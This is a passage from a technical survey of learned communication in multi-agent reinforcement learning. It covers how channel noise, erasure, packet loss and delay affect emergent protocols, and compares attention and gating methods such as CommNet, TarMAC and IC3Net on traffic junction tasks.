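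The theorem depends heavily on two of its assumptions. If the penalty is the same for one wrong attribute as for two, the theorem doesn't apply, and every code does equally well, failing in $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of messages at 10% noise. The theorem also assumes exactly as many messages as objects, which leaves no room for redundancy. Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that in a more general setting noise might instead promote error-correcting codes without structure, like the four-symbol code above.

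### Coloured shapes with substituted symbols

In their main experiment there were four colours, four shapes and 25 possible messages, nine more than necessary. The receiver had one output for colour and another for shape, each with its own error, and an extra training term encouraged the sender to give each object its own message. The averages over 100 runs were:

| Substitution in training | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Accuracy |
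|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 6% | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Structure peaked at around 10% noise. The gain over no noise is modest but reliable, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.76 to 0.82 without noise, 0.84 to 0.90 with it). Even without noise, the agents scored far above the 0.2 or less expected of a random code.

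Training with noise probably reduced accuracy even on a clean channel, because more runs learned poor codes. The test channel seems to have been noiseless. When trained with 16% noise, 47 of the 100 runs scored above 90%, which would be hard with two symbols if the channel were still replacing one in six during the test. Eighty runs exceeded 85% accuracy at 10% noise, but only four did at 30%.

Much of the structure came from the receiver's two outputs. Kuciński and colleagues tested this by shuffling the 16 objects and giving them new pairs of labels that no longer corresponded to colour and shape. The agents then developed languages structured around the new labels. Topographic similarity, measured against these labels, rose from 0.59 without noise to 0.87 at 12% noise, a larger gain than in the main experiment. This supports both theorems, since noise strengthened whatever structure the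 scoring favoured.

The effect depended on the setup. With exactly 16 messages for 16 objects, as the theorem assumes, training was unstable and the benefit of small amounts of noise was hard to detect. With 64 messages, the best noise level rose to 24%. When the channel altered the symbols the sender had chosen, instead of the probabilities it chose from, only noise levels of around 1% or less helped. When Kuciński and colleagues left some combinations of colour and shape out of training, the messages for those combinations did not fit the pattern until the agents had briefly trained on them.

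### Photographs with half the message missing

Vital and colleagues gave their agents a harder task and much more room in their messages. The sender used ten symbols to describe a photograph and never learned which of them the channel had erased. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the receiver chose the right photograph and −1 otherwise. The noise rose gradually during the first 300,000 of 750,000 training steps. The gradual increase helped the agents find a protocol sooner but made no difference to their final reward.

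The table gives the share of correct choices among 1,024 new photographs.

| Candidates in training | Erasure in training | Test with no erasure | Test with 50% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 1,024 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Training with noise did not hurt performance on a clean channel if the training game was hard enough. With only 16 candidates, a crude description is usually sufficient, and agents trained with noise learned a worse protocol.

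The protocols also worked at noise levels the agents had not trained on. Whether agents trained with 25%, 50% or 75% erasure made little difference to their accuracy at any test level. They lost almost no accuracy at 25% erasure, and chose correctly about 80% of the time at 50% and 30% to 40% of the time at 75%. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If $k$ symbols survive, the receiver can distinguish at most $20^k$ groups of photographs. Averaged over the number of symbols that survive, even a receiver using an ideal code would find the target among 1,024 candidates only about 95% of the time at 50% erasure and 56% at 75%.

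When Vital and colleagues masked a fixed number of symbols, agents trained on a noisy channel did far better than agents trained without noise. With 4,096 candidates, agents trained at 50% erasure still chose correctly about 75% of the time with five of the ten symbols masked. Agents trained without noise fell to that level after losing one symbol, and they did worst when the first symbol was masked. When the experimenters added noise to the images instead, agents trained on a noisy channel did no better than the others.

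Vital and colleagues attribute the robustness to redundancy. Half the symbols were usually enough, so the full message contained more than the receiver needed. But the masking test can't show whether the agents repeated themselves, used something like the sum in the example above, or described more details of the photograph than necessary.

### Erasure and deletion compared

Klamra and colleagues measured redundancy directly, as

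$$R(M) = 1 - \frac{H(M)}{H_{\max}(M)},$$

where $H(M)$ is the entropy of the messages and $H_{\max}(M)$ the largest entropy that messages of those lengths could have. In the example with four colours and four shapes, the object has 4 bits of entropy. Two symbols from an alphabet of four can carry 4 bits, so $R$ is 0. If the sender repeats both symbols, the messages could carry 8 bits, and $R$ is 0.5.

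The researchers expected noise to increase redundancy, but in most settings the redundancy of senders' messages fell or stayed the same as noise increased. The agents received a small penalty for message length, but removing it did not change the result. Senders responded to noise with longer messages only when deletion was combined with attribute lists.

Structure increased in two of the four combinations of input and damage. Moderate erasure raised topographic similarity when the sender saw lists of attributes, and medium and high levels of deletion raised it when the sender saw pictures. The pattern was unclear for erasure with pictures, and deletion had almost no effect with attribute lists. Received messages were less structured than sent messages, especially after deletions.

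Accuracy generally fell as noise increased. For pictures it never exceeded about 85%, compared with 20% for guessing, and deletion reduced it more than erasure did. For attribute lists, accuracy was about the same under deletion and erasure.

Klamra and colleagues also disrupted finished protocols by removing, replacing or reordering symbols. Agents trained with deletion became highly tolerant of deletions. Agents trained with erasure did not become more tolerant as training noise increased, and those using long messages about attribute lists became less tolerant of deletions, probably because they had learned to use the gaps to track each symbol's position.

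On this evidence, Klamra and colleagues suggest that structure or some other feature, rather than redundancy, may explain why agents trained with noise are robust. Their measure can understate redundancy, though, because their senders drew each symbol at random from learned probabilities, and random variation raises the entropy of messages. If a sender uses two symbols for "red" interchangeably, its messages count as less redundant although the receiver learns nothing more. Their agents also had less room for redundancy than those in the photograph game. Distinguishing the 503 concepts takes at least 2.7 symbols from an alphabet of ten, and messages could have at most five. In the photograph game, senders could transmit up to 43 bits, while picking one of 4,096 photographs takes 12.

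### Replying to the sender

In all three studies, the sender could only protect its message in advance. *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair* (Nikolaus, 2024) let the receiver reply. The sender described an object with four attributes of four values each, using ten binary symbols, and the receiver chose between two objects. The channel erased between 0% and 90% of the symbols. After each symbol, the receiver could send back one bit, which reached the sender undamaged.

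The reply channel raised accuracy on new objects at every noise level, most of all at 70% erasure. When the noise was switched off after training, agents with and without the channel did about equally well. However, the messages of agents that could reply had substantially lower topographic similarity.

The receiver's one-bit reply was related to the symbol it had just received and to the attributes of the two candidates. It was unrelated to whether the last symbol had been erased, so it was not a request to repeat. The receiver sees both candidates and the sender only one, so a hint about how they differ can save the sender from describing what they share. When Nikolaus trained receivers to signal only that a symbol was missing, the agents did better than without replies but worse than those that developed their own use for the bit. He found similar patterns in all three runs he analysed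 in detail.

A sender can also check its own message. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave agents an echo of what the channel had transmitted. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the message they had meant to send. This depended on the echo, which the environment supplied, but the agents had to learn what to compare it with and how to respond.

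### Does noise produce structure or only redundancy?

Noise favors codes that still work when messages are damaged, and which codes do depends on the game. When Kuciński and colleagues gave credit for each attribute and left little room for spare symbols, noise increased structure. Vital and colleagues gave no partial credit and left plenty of room, and their agents learned messages with more information than the task required. Preliminary experiments by Klamra and colleagues also suggest that the game's design matters. Structured messages rarely emerged when they scored only whether the receiver picked the right object. Scoring only the attributes sometimes led to accurate, structured protocols, but training was less stable.

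Partial credit cannot be the whole explanation, because Klamra and colleagues report that noise also increased structure in Nikolaus's version of the game without replies, where only the right object earned a reward. One possible reason is that structured codes are easier to learn from fragments. A ten-symbol message has 1,024 possible patterns of gaps, and if each symbol has a fixed meaning, the receiver need not learn to read each pattern separately. None of these experiments tested this explanation. A direct test would train the same agents at the same noise levels with and without partial credit, and with short and long messages.

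## Guiding a robot over a noisy physical channel

When a damaged command sends a robot to the wrong place, a partner that can see it may still correct the mistake, whereas a round of the referential games ended after one wrong answer. *Effective Communications* (Tung, Kobus and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation with two agents on a grid. The guide sees everything, including a treasure in one of the cells. The scout sees nothing, and at each step it moves one or two cells in any of eight directions, which gives it 16 possible moves. The agents receive a reward of 10 when the scout reaches the treasure and −1 for every other step, so they do best by getting there quickly. In some runs, the scout also slipped to a random neighbouring cell 5% of the time.

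### Reliable commands and cheap mistakes

Engineers usually design a robot's behaviour and its radio link separately. They choose the link's code to deliver as many commands intact as possible, regardless of what the commands mean.

Suppose the scout has only four moves and the guide sends a 2-bit command. If the channel flips each bit 10% of the time, both bits arrive intact in $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of cases. The guide could instead send each bit three times, and the scout could take the majority. The scout gets a bit wrong only if at least two copies flip, which happens $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$ of the time. The scout now gets the whole command right in $0.972^2 = 94\%$ of cases, but the command takes six bits instead of two. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for the error rate with any number of copies.

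The agents can also reduce the damage without sending more bits, by choosing which command gets which codeword:

| Move | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 00 | 00 |
| East | 01 | 01 |
| South | 10 | 11 |
| West | 11 | 10 |
| Command arrives intact | 81% | 81% |
| Scout goes the opposite way | 9% | 1% |

In code 1, flipping only the first bit turns north into south and east into west. In code 2, this happens only if both bits flip. A scout that goes east instead of north may still get closer to the treasure, but one that goes south usually moves farther away. The most likely errors should therefore lead to the most similar meanings, as in the theorem of Kuciński and colleagues. A code designed without regard to the moves need not follow this rule, but agents that learn the code and the moves together can discover it from the reward.

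### What Tung and colleagues tested

The guide could use the channel 7 or 10 times per step. The experiments covered three kinds of noise:

- **Bit flips.** The guide sends bits and the channel flips each one with a fixed probability.
- **Gaussian noise.** The channel adds a normally distributed random number to each value the guide sends. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0 to 23 decibels. At 0 decibels, signal and noise have equal power, and a transmitted +1 arrives as a negative number 16% of the time. At 10 decibels this happens less than 0.1% of the time.
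- **Bursty noise.** With a probability of 10% or 20%, the Gaussian noise becomes much stronger, as if another transmitter nearby had interfered. Nearly a third of the signs are then wrong.

Both agents learned by Q-learning. With seven bits, the guide's network estimated a value for each of the 128 possible signals, and the scout's network used the signal it received to estimate a value for each of the 16 moves. The agents learned separately, each treating the other as part of its environment, so no gradient crossed the channel. On the Gaussian and bursty channels, the guide could also send any real numbers, within a limit on average power. Q-learning can't estimate a separate value for each of infinitely many signals, so in this case the guide used DDPG, an actor-critic method. One network output the signal, a second estimated its value, and the first was trained by following the gradient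 of that estimate. Each experiment ran for 500,000 episodes.

For comparison, Tung and colleagues trained a single agent to find the treasure without any channel, then sent its chosen moves with a standard (7,4) Hamming code. The code adds three check bits to four data bits, enough for 16 moves, and corrects any single flipped bit. If the channel flips 10% of bits, the decoder recovers the move 85% of the time, compared with 66% for four unprotected bits, but after two flips it always outputs a wrong move. The researchers assigned codewords to moves either at random or by hand, giving similar moves neighbouring codewords.

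Jointly trained agents needed fewer steps than both versions on all three channels. In one example with 20% bit flips, two flips changed the guide's command from "two cells along one axis" to "one cell diagonally", which still brought the scout closer. With the hand-assigned Hamming code, an error produced a very different move and added a step. The learned scout also mapped many more of the 128 possible signals to some moves than to others, while a Hamming decoder maps exactly 8 to each move.

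Tung and colleagues found that the jointly trained agents did worse than a conventional design that computed the shortest path to the treasure and sent its moves with the same Hamming code. They attribute the gap to the limits of Q-learning and the difficulty of learning under noise. Joint learning beat separate design only when the agents also had to learn how to navigate, though a few lines of ordinary code can find the shortest path on an empty grid.

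Joint learning had a larger advantage on the bursty channel than on the Gaussian one, especially when the guide could send only +1 or −1. Letting the guide send real numbers helped most when the noise was strong. Based on channel capacity, we would expect the opposite, because real-valued signals add negligible capacity when the noise is strong and more as it weakens. But capacity measures how many bits can get through reliably over long messages, whereas the guide sends one short message per step and can correct a mistake at the next.

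Tung and colleagues then removed the grid, so that the agents only had to transmit a block of bits correctly. Three learning methods beat the Hamming code on the Gaussian channel, by an average of 1.24, 2.58 and 3.70 decibels. The best could tolerate about 2.3 times as much noise power for the same error rate. If the Hamming decoder rounded each received number to a bit before decoding, some of this gain came from the learned receiver's use of the unrounded numbers. The learned method took 323 microseconds to encode and decode a message, and the Hamming code took 286.

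An earlier study, *Learning-Based Physical Layer Communications for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2018), had found that a designed code did well when the channel flipped 5% of bits, but that learned messages did better at higher error rates. The learned code protected some information more strongly than the rest. Tung and colleagues objected that in this task, where two agents must step on a goal square at the same time, agents trained without communication would have earned more reward than the communicating ones did.

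### Passing gradients through a real channel

Tung's agents learned slowly on the bit-flip channel because they learned only from the reward. Gradients would give the guide more information, but they can't pass through a channel that carries bits. Foerster and colleagues avoided this problem in DIAL by training on a noisy continuous channel instead of the real one. Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, sent real bits during training and still computed an exact gradient.

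Suppose the channel carries one of four messages, 0 to 3, and each stands for a quarter of the range from 0 to 1. The width of a quarter is $\delta = 0.25$. The agents proceed as follows:

1. The sender's network outputs a number, $z = 0.30$.
2. Sender and receiver each draw the same random offset $\varepsilon$ between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$, say 0.05. They use identical random number generators with the same starting value, so sharing the offset takes no bits.
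3. The sender adds the offset and gets 0.35. This lies in the second quarter, so it sends message 1.
4. The receiver takes the centre of that quarter, 0.375, and subtracts the offset. Its estimate is $\hat z = 0.325$.

With an offset of −0.10, the sum would be 0.20, the message 0 and the estimate 0.225. Over all possible offsets, the estimates are spread evenly between 0.175 and 0.425, which is exactly $z \pm \delta/2$. (Sums that fall outside the range wrap round to the other end, and the receiver corrects for this.) The whole procedure is therefore equivalent to

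$$\hat z = z + e,$$

where $e$ is random noise that does not depend on $z$. If the sender raises $z$ to 0.31, the range of estimates moves up by 0.01, so the derivative of $\hat z$ with respect to $z$ is exactly 1. Ordinary rounding would give 0.375 for every $z$ between 0.25 and 0.5, and the derivative would be zero. Signal engineers call the shared random offset "dither".

The equivalence no longer holds if the channel alters messages. Suppose it often turns message 1 into 3 but rarely turns 0 into anything else. The error then depends on $z$ in a way the agents do not know, so the derivative is unknown too. Freed and colleagues therefore had the sender rename the messages by a random permutation before transmission and the receiver reverse the permutation. A damaged message is then equally likely to turn into any of the others, whatever the channel does. They also replaced the range from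 0 to 1 with a circle, which has no ends. The receiver's estimate is then the sender's point on the circle, rotated by a random angle that does not depend on that point. The gradient can pass through this rotation without a model of the channel.

After a random renaming, a single flipped bit is as likely to turn "north" into "south" as into "north-east". The method gains a usable gradient, but the sender can no longer assign similar commands to codewords that the channel tends to confuse, which helped Tung's scout. The sender can still protect against errors by repeating information across several numbers in the message.

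Freed and colleagues tested two agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent could send ten 4-bit numbers, or 40 bits, per step. In the hidden-goal task, each agent saw its own position and the other's goal. The channel flipped zeros 10% of the time and ones 5% of the time, so the noise depended on the message. At these rates, about a quarter of the numbers arrive damaged. Without noise, the agents learned almost as fast as agents that exchanged real numbers. With noise, they learned more slowly and performed worse in the end, but agents that treated messages as actions, as in RIAL, failed completely.

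In the other task, agents could see a goal only from a neighbouring cell, so they had to search. Without noise, the shared-offset agents did better than agents that could not communicate but worse than agents that exchanged real numbers. When the channel flipped 2% of zeros and 1% of ones, neither discrete method made much progress. This noise was a fifth as strong as in the hidden-goal task, so an unbiased gradient alone does not make learning through a noisy channel stable.

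### Choosing how many bits to send

In Freed's experiments, every message had the same length. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, in *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025), let the agents vary the length. The sender may output any real number $z$, positive or negative, and the message is an integer. Integers near zero get short bit strings, and zero itself takes no bits. The agents pay a penalty for each number they send, proportional to

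$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right).$$

This approximates the length of the message and, unlike the true length, has a useful gradient. It is 0 bits for $z = 0$, 1.6 bits for $|z| = \delta$ and 4.4 bits for $|z| = 10\delta$. The shared offset always blurs $z$ by the same amount, so a sender that needs the receiver to distinguish many cases must spread its values of $z$ over a wider range, which takes more bits.

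Kapoor and colleagues first trained a speaker that sees a goal and a listener that must walk to it. The goal was one of six cells on an 8 × 8 grid. The most common came up 51.5% of the time and the rarest 0.3%. The listener always succeeded. The speaker used 0.25 bits on average for the most common goal and 15.98 for the rarest, which it had seen in only 52 training episodes. Three bits are enough to distinguish six goals, though Kapoor and colleagues compare the 0.25 bits with the 6 needed to name any of the grid's 64 cells. The speaker averaged 4.75 bits overall, while a code with one bit for the most common goal and up to five for the rarest would average 1.84, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.81. As with Chaabouni's agents, the length penalty led to short messages for frequent goals, but the code was far from compact.

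Kapoor and colleagues then added the method to four existing systems for larger teams, and to a plain Transformer, a network built from attention layers. They ran each setting five times. The table compares some of the results with those of the same systems sending 32-bit numbers. IC3Net lets each agent decide whether to send, and TarMAC uses attention.

| Task | System | Change in success rate (95% interval) | Bits sent |
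|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cars crossing junctions | IC3Net | +6.0% (0.1 to 13.4) | 37 times fewer |
| 20 cars crossing junctions | TarMAC | −5.8% (−10.7 to −0.6) | 12 times fewer |
| 20 cars crossing junctions | Transformer | 0.0% (−0.2 to 0.2) | 180,000 times fewer |
| 10 predators chasing prey | TarMAC | +49.9% (−3.2 to 98.5) | 17 times fewer |
| 10 predators chasing prey | Transformer | −9.7% (−11.7 to −8.4) | 7,600 times fewer |
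| Football attack | IC3Net | +467% (12 to 428) | 47 times fewer |

The savings in bits are large and consistent, but the effect on success is mostly too uncertain to judge, and the reported football gain lies outside its own published interval. Rounding every number to 4 bits beat the adaptive method for TarMAC at the junctions, but for another system, MAGIC, in the predator task, it led to less than half the success rate with about the same number of bits. At the junctions, the Transformer team did equally well with 1/180,000 of the bits, so it may not have needed the messages. Kapoor and colleagues did not test this by comparing it with a team trained without a channel.

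### Lost messages

The speaker in the toy task usually sent nothing for the most common goal, so on a link that loses messages, its listener could not tell this silence from a lost message. Loss is also a more realistic problem than corrupted messages. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* that digital systems send data in packets with an error-detecting code. If the check fails, the receiver discards the packet, so an agent gets either the intact message or nothing. The sender can try again, but only until the robot has to act.

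*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* shows how badly agents can do if they have never met loss in training. In a chase game, the experimenters varied the distance over which messages got through. The average rewards were:

| Team | Perfect link | Severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with every message arriving | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| Trained with 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 |
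| Trained without messages | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| Dropped messages and extra rewards | 134.7 | 138.0 |

The extra rewards are for acting on intact messages and ignoring lost ones. The last team seems to have learned to cope with loss, but it scored as well with almost no messages as with all of them, so its advantage probably came from better actions rather than better communication. The results of the team trained without messages support this. That team did badly when messages arrived, presumably because it had never seen any, but under severe loss it nearly matched the first team's score on a perfect link. The scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 88 for the last team under severe loss.

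Hu and colleagues left the trained agents unchanged and added a module, Herald, to each receiver. Herald learns how teammates' messages usually change over time, predicts the missing ones and estimates how reliable each prediction is. In battles from the computer game StarCraft, teams with Herald kept 92.1% of their ideal win rate when the channel lost 90% of packets, which left an average of ten steps between messages from a given teammate. Kapoor and colleagues avoided StarCraft because teams can often win its battles without communicating, so the 92.1% may partly reflect how little the game depends on messages.

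### Late messages and what the experiments omit

Whether a late message is still useful depends on what it encodes. "The goal is in the north-east" remains true a few steps later, but "go two cells east" may be wrong by then. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, score a delayed message by how much it helps compared with no message, minus a penalty for how far it shifts the receiver's choice of action from the choice an up-to-date message would have led to. Agents learn to predict this score and request messages only when it is positive. Senders include predictions of their future observations so that messages are less out of date on arrival. The method performed better on average than other communication methods under random delays of limited length.

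All these experiments were simulated, and most model one kind of damage at a time. Gao models late messages and Hu models lost ones, but neither models both. Hu and colleagues also assume synchronised clocks and messages that fit into one packet. None of the experiments covers messages cut off partway, which a later section discusses. Bit flips remain a common test, for instance in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026), although applications on ordinary digital links rarely encounter them. Even Tung's bursty channel is simpler than real interference, because strong noise on one value does not make it more likely on the next.

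Tung's guide was also the only sender on its channel. In a team, agents share a network, and more traffic can cause longer delays and more lost messages. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that delays are fixed and known in advance, and points out that agents have no reason to send less if sending carries no penalty. Packets also contain more than the message itself. The error-detecting code typically takes 16 or 32 bits, several times the length of the guide's 4-bit command, so sending fewer packets may reduce traffic more than shortening each message.

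## The traffic junction: attention over messages from many agents

When 20 cars approach a group of crossings and all of them broadcast, each car receives 19 messages, most of them from cars it will never meet. Attention can help a car find the one or two messages that matter, but it does not reduce the number of messages sent. Papers on learned communication often treat finding the relevant messages and sending fewer of them as one problem.

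### The task

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced the traffic junction as a test for teams whose members come and go. In the main version, two roads cross on a 14 × 14 grid. Cars enter at random from four directions, with at most ten on the grid at a time, and each follows one of three routes. At every step a car either moves one cell forward or brakes. It knows its own position and route and sees only the cells that touch its own, but it can send messages to every other car.

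Two cars in the same cell collide, which lowers the team's reward by 10. At each step, every car on the grid also lowers it by 0.01 times the number of steps the car has spent there. A collision therefore lowers the reward more than one car would by staying on the grid for a full 40-step episode. An episode with any collision counts as a failure. The task also has an easy version, with two one-way roads on a 7 × 7 grid and up to five cars, and a hard version, with four connected junctions on an 18 × 18 grid and up to 20 cars.

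Cars that see only a short distance can avoid many collisions without messages, for example by following a fixed rule about who gives way. Even when cars could communicate, those coming from the left never yielded to the others. But some collisions are hard to avoid by sight alone. When one car is directly behind another, the rear car sees the front one but does not know whether it is about to brake. If the front car brakes while the rear car moves, they collide. A message about the front car's intention would prevent this.

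### Averaging every message

CommNet, the network that Sukhbaatar's group tested on this task, has the simplest possible rule for combining messages. Each car $j$ has a hidden state $h_j$, a vector that its network computes from what it sees. It broadcasts this vector, receives the average of everyone else's, and computes a new hidden state from both:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}, \qquad h_j' = f(h_j, c_j),$$

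where $J$ is the number of cars. The cars can repeat the exchange before they act. The average has the same length however many cars there are, and gradients flow through it from every receiver to every sender. In the terms of Eccles's group, the cars therefore train as one joint system and not as separate learners.

When the cars' networks had memory, CommNet failed in 1.6% of episodes on the main junction, and cars without a communication channel failed in 9.4%. On the hard version, the failure rates were 22.5% and 26.9%, with standard deviations of about 6 points over five runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Cars that sent discrete symbols did no better there than cars that sent nothing.

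Sukhbaatar and colleagues also examined the cars' messages. Most were vectors close to zero, and the rest formed distinct clusters. To find out what the clusters meant, they ran the junction with only two cars and recorded each message whenever one of the cars braked. The messages in each cluster came from a car in one or two particular places, and the other car tended to brake at cells where a collision was possible. This is better evidence than a plot of messages alone, because it relates one car's message to the other car's action. However, they did not test whether changing a message would make the other car drive on.

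The near-silence suggests how averaging can work. If 18 of the 19 messages are zero, the average is the remaining message divided by 19, and a network can learn to scale it back up. Averaging fails if several cars have important messages for different receivers, because every car gets nearly the same mixture.

### Signatures, values and queries

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) replaces the average with the attention formula described earlier. Each message has a signature of 16 numbers, which serves as the key, and a value of 32 numbers, which holds the content. All cars broadcast both parts. At the next step, each receiver computes a query from its hidden state, compares it with every signature, and adds up the values using the resulting weights.

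In the hard junction a receiver weighs 20 messages, because TarMAC includes the receiver's own. With equal weights, each message would get 0.05. If one signature scores 3 points higher than the others, and the others are all equal, its message gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+19) = 0.51$. With a 5-point lead, the weight is 0.89. Another receiver with a different query can give most of its weight to a different car's message. The sender does not have to know which cars need its message. Its signature might mean "for cars travelling from west to east", and any car on that road would then have a matching query.

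A second round lets cars respond to what they have just heard. After the first round, each car updates its hidden state,

$$h_j' = \tanh\left(W\,[\,c_j \,\|\, h_j\,]\right),$$

where $[\,c_j \,\|\, h_j\,]$ is the received mixture and the old state joined end to end and $W$ is a learned matrix. It then computes a new signature, value and query from $h_j'$ and the exchange starts again. Suppose car B learns in the first round that car A will not stop, and decides to brake. In the second round it can tell car C, which is behind it. One round would have been too early for B to know.

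Das's group reported these success rates, with standard errors over five runs:

| Cars | Easy junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 84.9% ± 4.3 | 74.1% ± 3.9 |
| CommNet | 99.7% ± 0.1 | 78.9% ± 3.4 |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 84.6% ± 3.2 |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 97.1% ± 1.6 |

On the easy junction, averaging works almost perfectly. On the hard one, a single round of attention beats CommNet by 5.7 points, which is little more than one standard error of the difference, though Das and colleagues call the gain significant. The second round adds 12.5 points, about three and a half standard errors. Further rounds did not help. CommNet appears only once in the comparison, so the results do not show how much a second round would have helped without attention.

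The message value could shrink to a single number with almost no loss in performance. Das's group suggest that one real number can take enough distinct values to encode everything the cars need to convey. But the cars still sent a 16-number signature, which also affects what the receiver gets because it determines the attention weights.

Attention should help most when receivers need different things, and another of their tasks weakly supports this. Four agents searched a large picture for coloured shapes. When all four were looking for red, they succeeded 89.5% of the time with either attention or averaging. When they had different targets, they succeeded 85.8% of the time with attention and 82.4% with averaging, but this difference is again only about one standard error.

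Averaging can even outperform attention. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023), each agent gets one of two labels drawn from a larger set and must state how many of the other agents have the same label. With three agents and a set of 24 labels, averaging earned 0.993 of the maximum reward and attention earned 0.847. With eight agents and a set of three labels, the scores were 0.930 and 0.858. Attention also learned more slowly, since it has more parameters to train.

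The game suits averaging because every message matters equally. Attention weights also add up to one, so a receiver that attended only to matching labels could not tell one match from five. More surprisingly, averaging worked well even when the labels outnumbered the 16 numbers in a message. In a smaller version with eight labels, Vanneste and colleagues found that the agents used two of the four numbers in each message. From label to label, one number rose roughly exponentially and the other roughly logarithmically. The messages therefore lay along a curve, and nearly every pair had a different midpoint, so a receiver could usually work out both labels from the average of their messages.

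### Choosing what to hear and choosing what to send

TarMAC's attention weights don't change how much the cars transmit. A message of 48 numbers takes 1,536 bits at 32 bits each, so 20 cars send 30,720 bits per round even if each broadcast reaches every car at once, and twice that with two rounds. CommNet's near-zero vectors take as many bits as any others, so a car that sends one isn't actually silent.

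To save bandwidth, the agents have to decide before the message leaves the sender. One way is a gate, a yes-or-no output that determines whether an agent sends at all. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added one to CommNet and called the result IC3Net. Each hidden state in the average is multiplied by a gate $g_{j'}$, which is 0 or 1:

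$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j' \neq j} g_{j'}\,h_{j'},$$

with $C$ a learned matrix. The gate is a discrete choice, so IC3Net trains it with REINFORCE. Softmax weights are smooth and let gradients through, which is one reason to prefer soft attention when bandwidth is plentiful.

Singh and colleagues designed the gate mainly for agents with conflicting interests. They trained predators to search a grid for a stationary prey, and trained the prey too, rewarding it until a predator reached it. The prey learned to send nothing, and predators that had to share the reward stopped sending once they had arrived. Das's group point out that soft attention cannot silence an agent completely, because its weights are never exactly zero and some of the agent's state always leaks to its rivals. Das's group therefore combined the two methods, using gates to decide whether to send and attention to decide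 how much to listen. In the largest search task, this reduced the average from 52.4 steps to 41.7, or to 35.6 with two rounds of communication.

IC3Net also did much better than CommNet on traffic junctions where the cars could not see. It succeeded 89.3% of the time on the medium version, against 54.3% for CommNet, and 72.4% against 50.2% on the hard one. These results don't measure the effect of gating, because Singh's group fixed the gate open for the junctions. The gain came from IC3Net's other change, training each car on its own reward instead of the team's average. In the largest search task, a gate fixed open also did as well as a learned one (50.2 steps against 52.4, with a margin of 3.4 each).

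A gate has no reason to close if sending is free. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a game where one of five agents knows a secret number that stays the same for 20 steps, so a single broadcast is enough. Without gates, the agent with the secret sent 76 messages, which is one to each of four partners at 19 steps. With IC3Net's gate it still sent 63.9. Vijay and colleagues then trained the gates on

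$$R - \lambda \sum_{i,j} c_{ij},$$

where $R$ is the reward from the task, $c_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ sends to agent $j$, and $\lambda$ is the price of a message. The number fell to 6.5, while the partners, who had nothing to tell, stopped sending altogether. Their average return fell only from 17.9 to 17.1.

Agents that are penalized for sending messages from the start of training tend to stop sending before they have learned anything worth sending. Vijay's group therefore penalized messages in only half of the episodes and told the agents when the penalty applied. They also found that TarMAC was the worst of their three architectures for gating, and that it improved when they scored each message separately instead of with a softmax. They suspect that the softmax interferes with gating. A softmax makes each message's weight depend on which others arrived, so when one sender closes its gate,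 the receiver weights the remaining messages differently.

*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) introduces ATOC, in which "attention" means deciding whether to communicate. Every 15 steps, a small network takes an agent's own hidden state and estimates whether communication would help. If so, the agent forms a group with a limited number of neighbours, and they exchange hidden states. The network's training target is the rescaled difference between the critic's estimate for the actions the group chose together and its estimate for the actions the members would have chosen alone. Wittner calls this yes-or-no decision hard attention, in contrast to TarMAC's soft weights.

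When 50 agents tried to occupy 50 landmarks, ATOC's agents covered 92% of the landmarks, agents trained without a channel covered 22%, and CommNet's covered 12%. Jiang and Lu attribute CommNet's result to the noise from averaging dozens of irrelevant messages. They did not count how many messages ATOC saved.

| Method | Who selects | When | Effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | Nobody | | None |
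| TarMAC | Receiver | After the message arrives | None |
| IC3Net | Sender | Before sending | Small if sending is free |
| Gates with a price | Sender | Before sending | Large |
| ATOC | Agent that starts a group | Before sending | Limits messages to small groups |

Hard attention at the receiver would not save bandwidth either if the whole message had already arrived. Cars could first send only their signatures, which make up a third of TarMAC's message, and send a value when another car asked for it, but this would add a delay.

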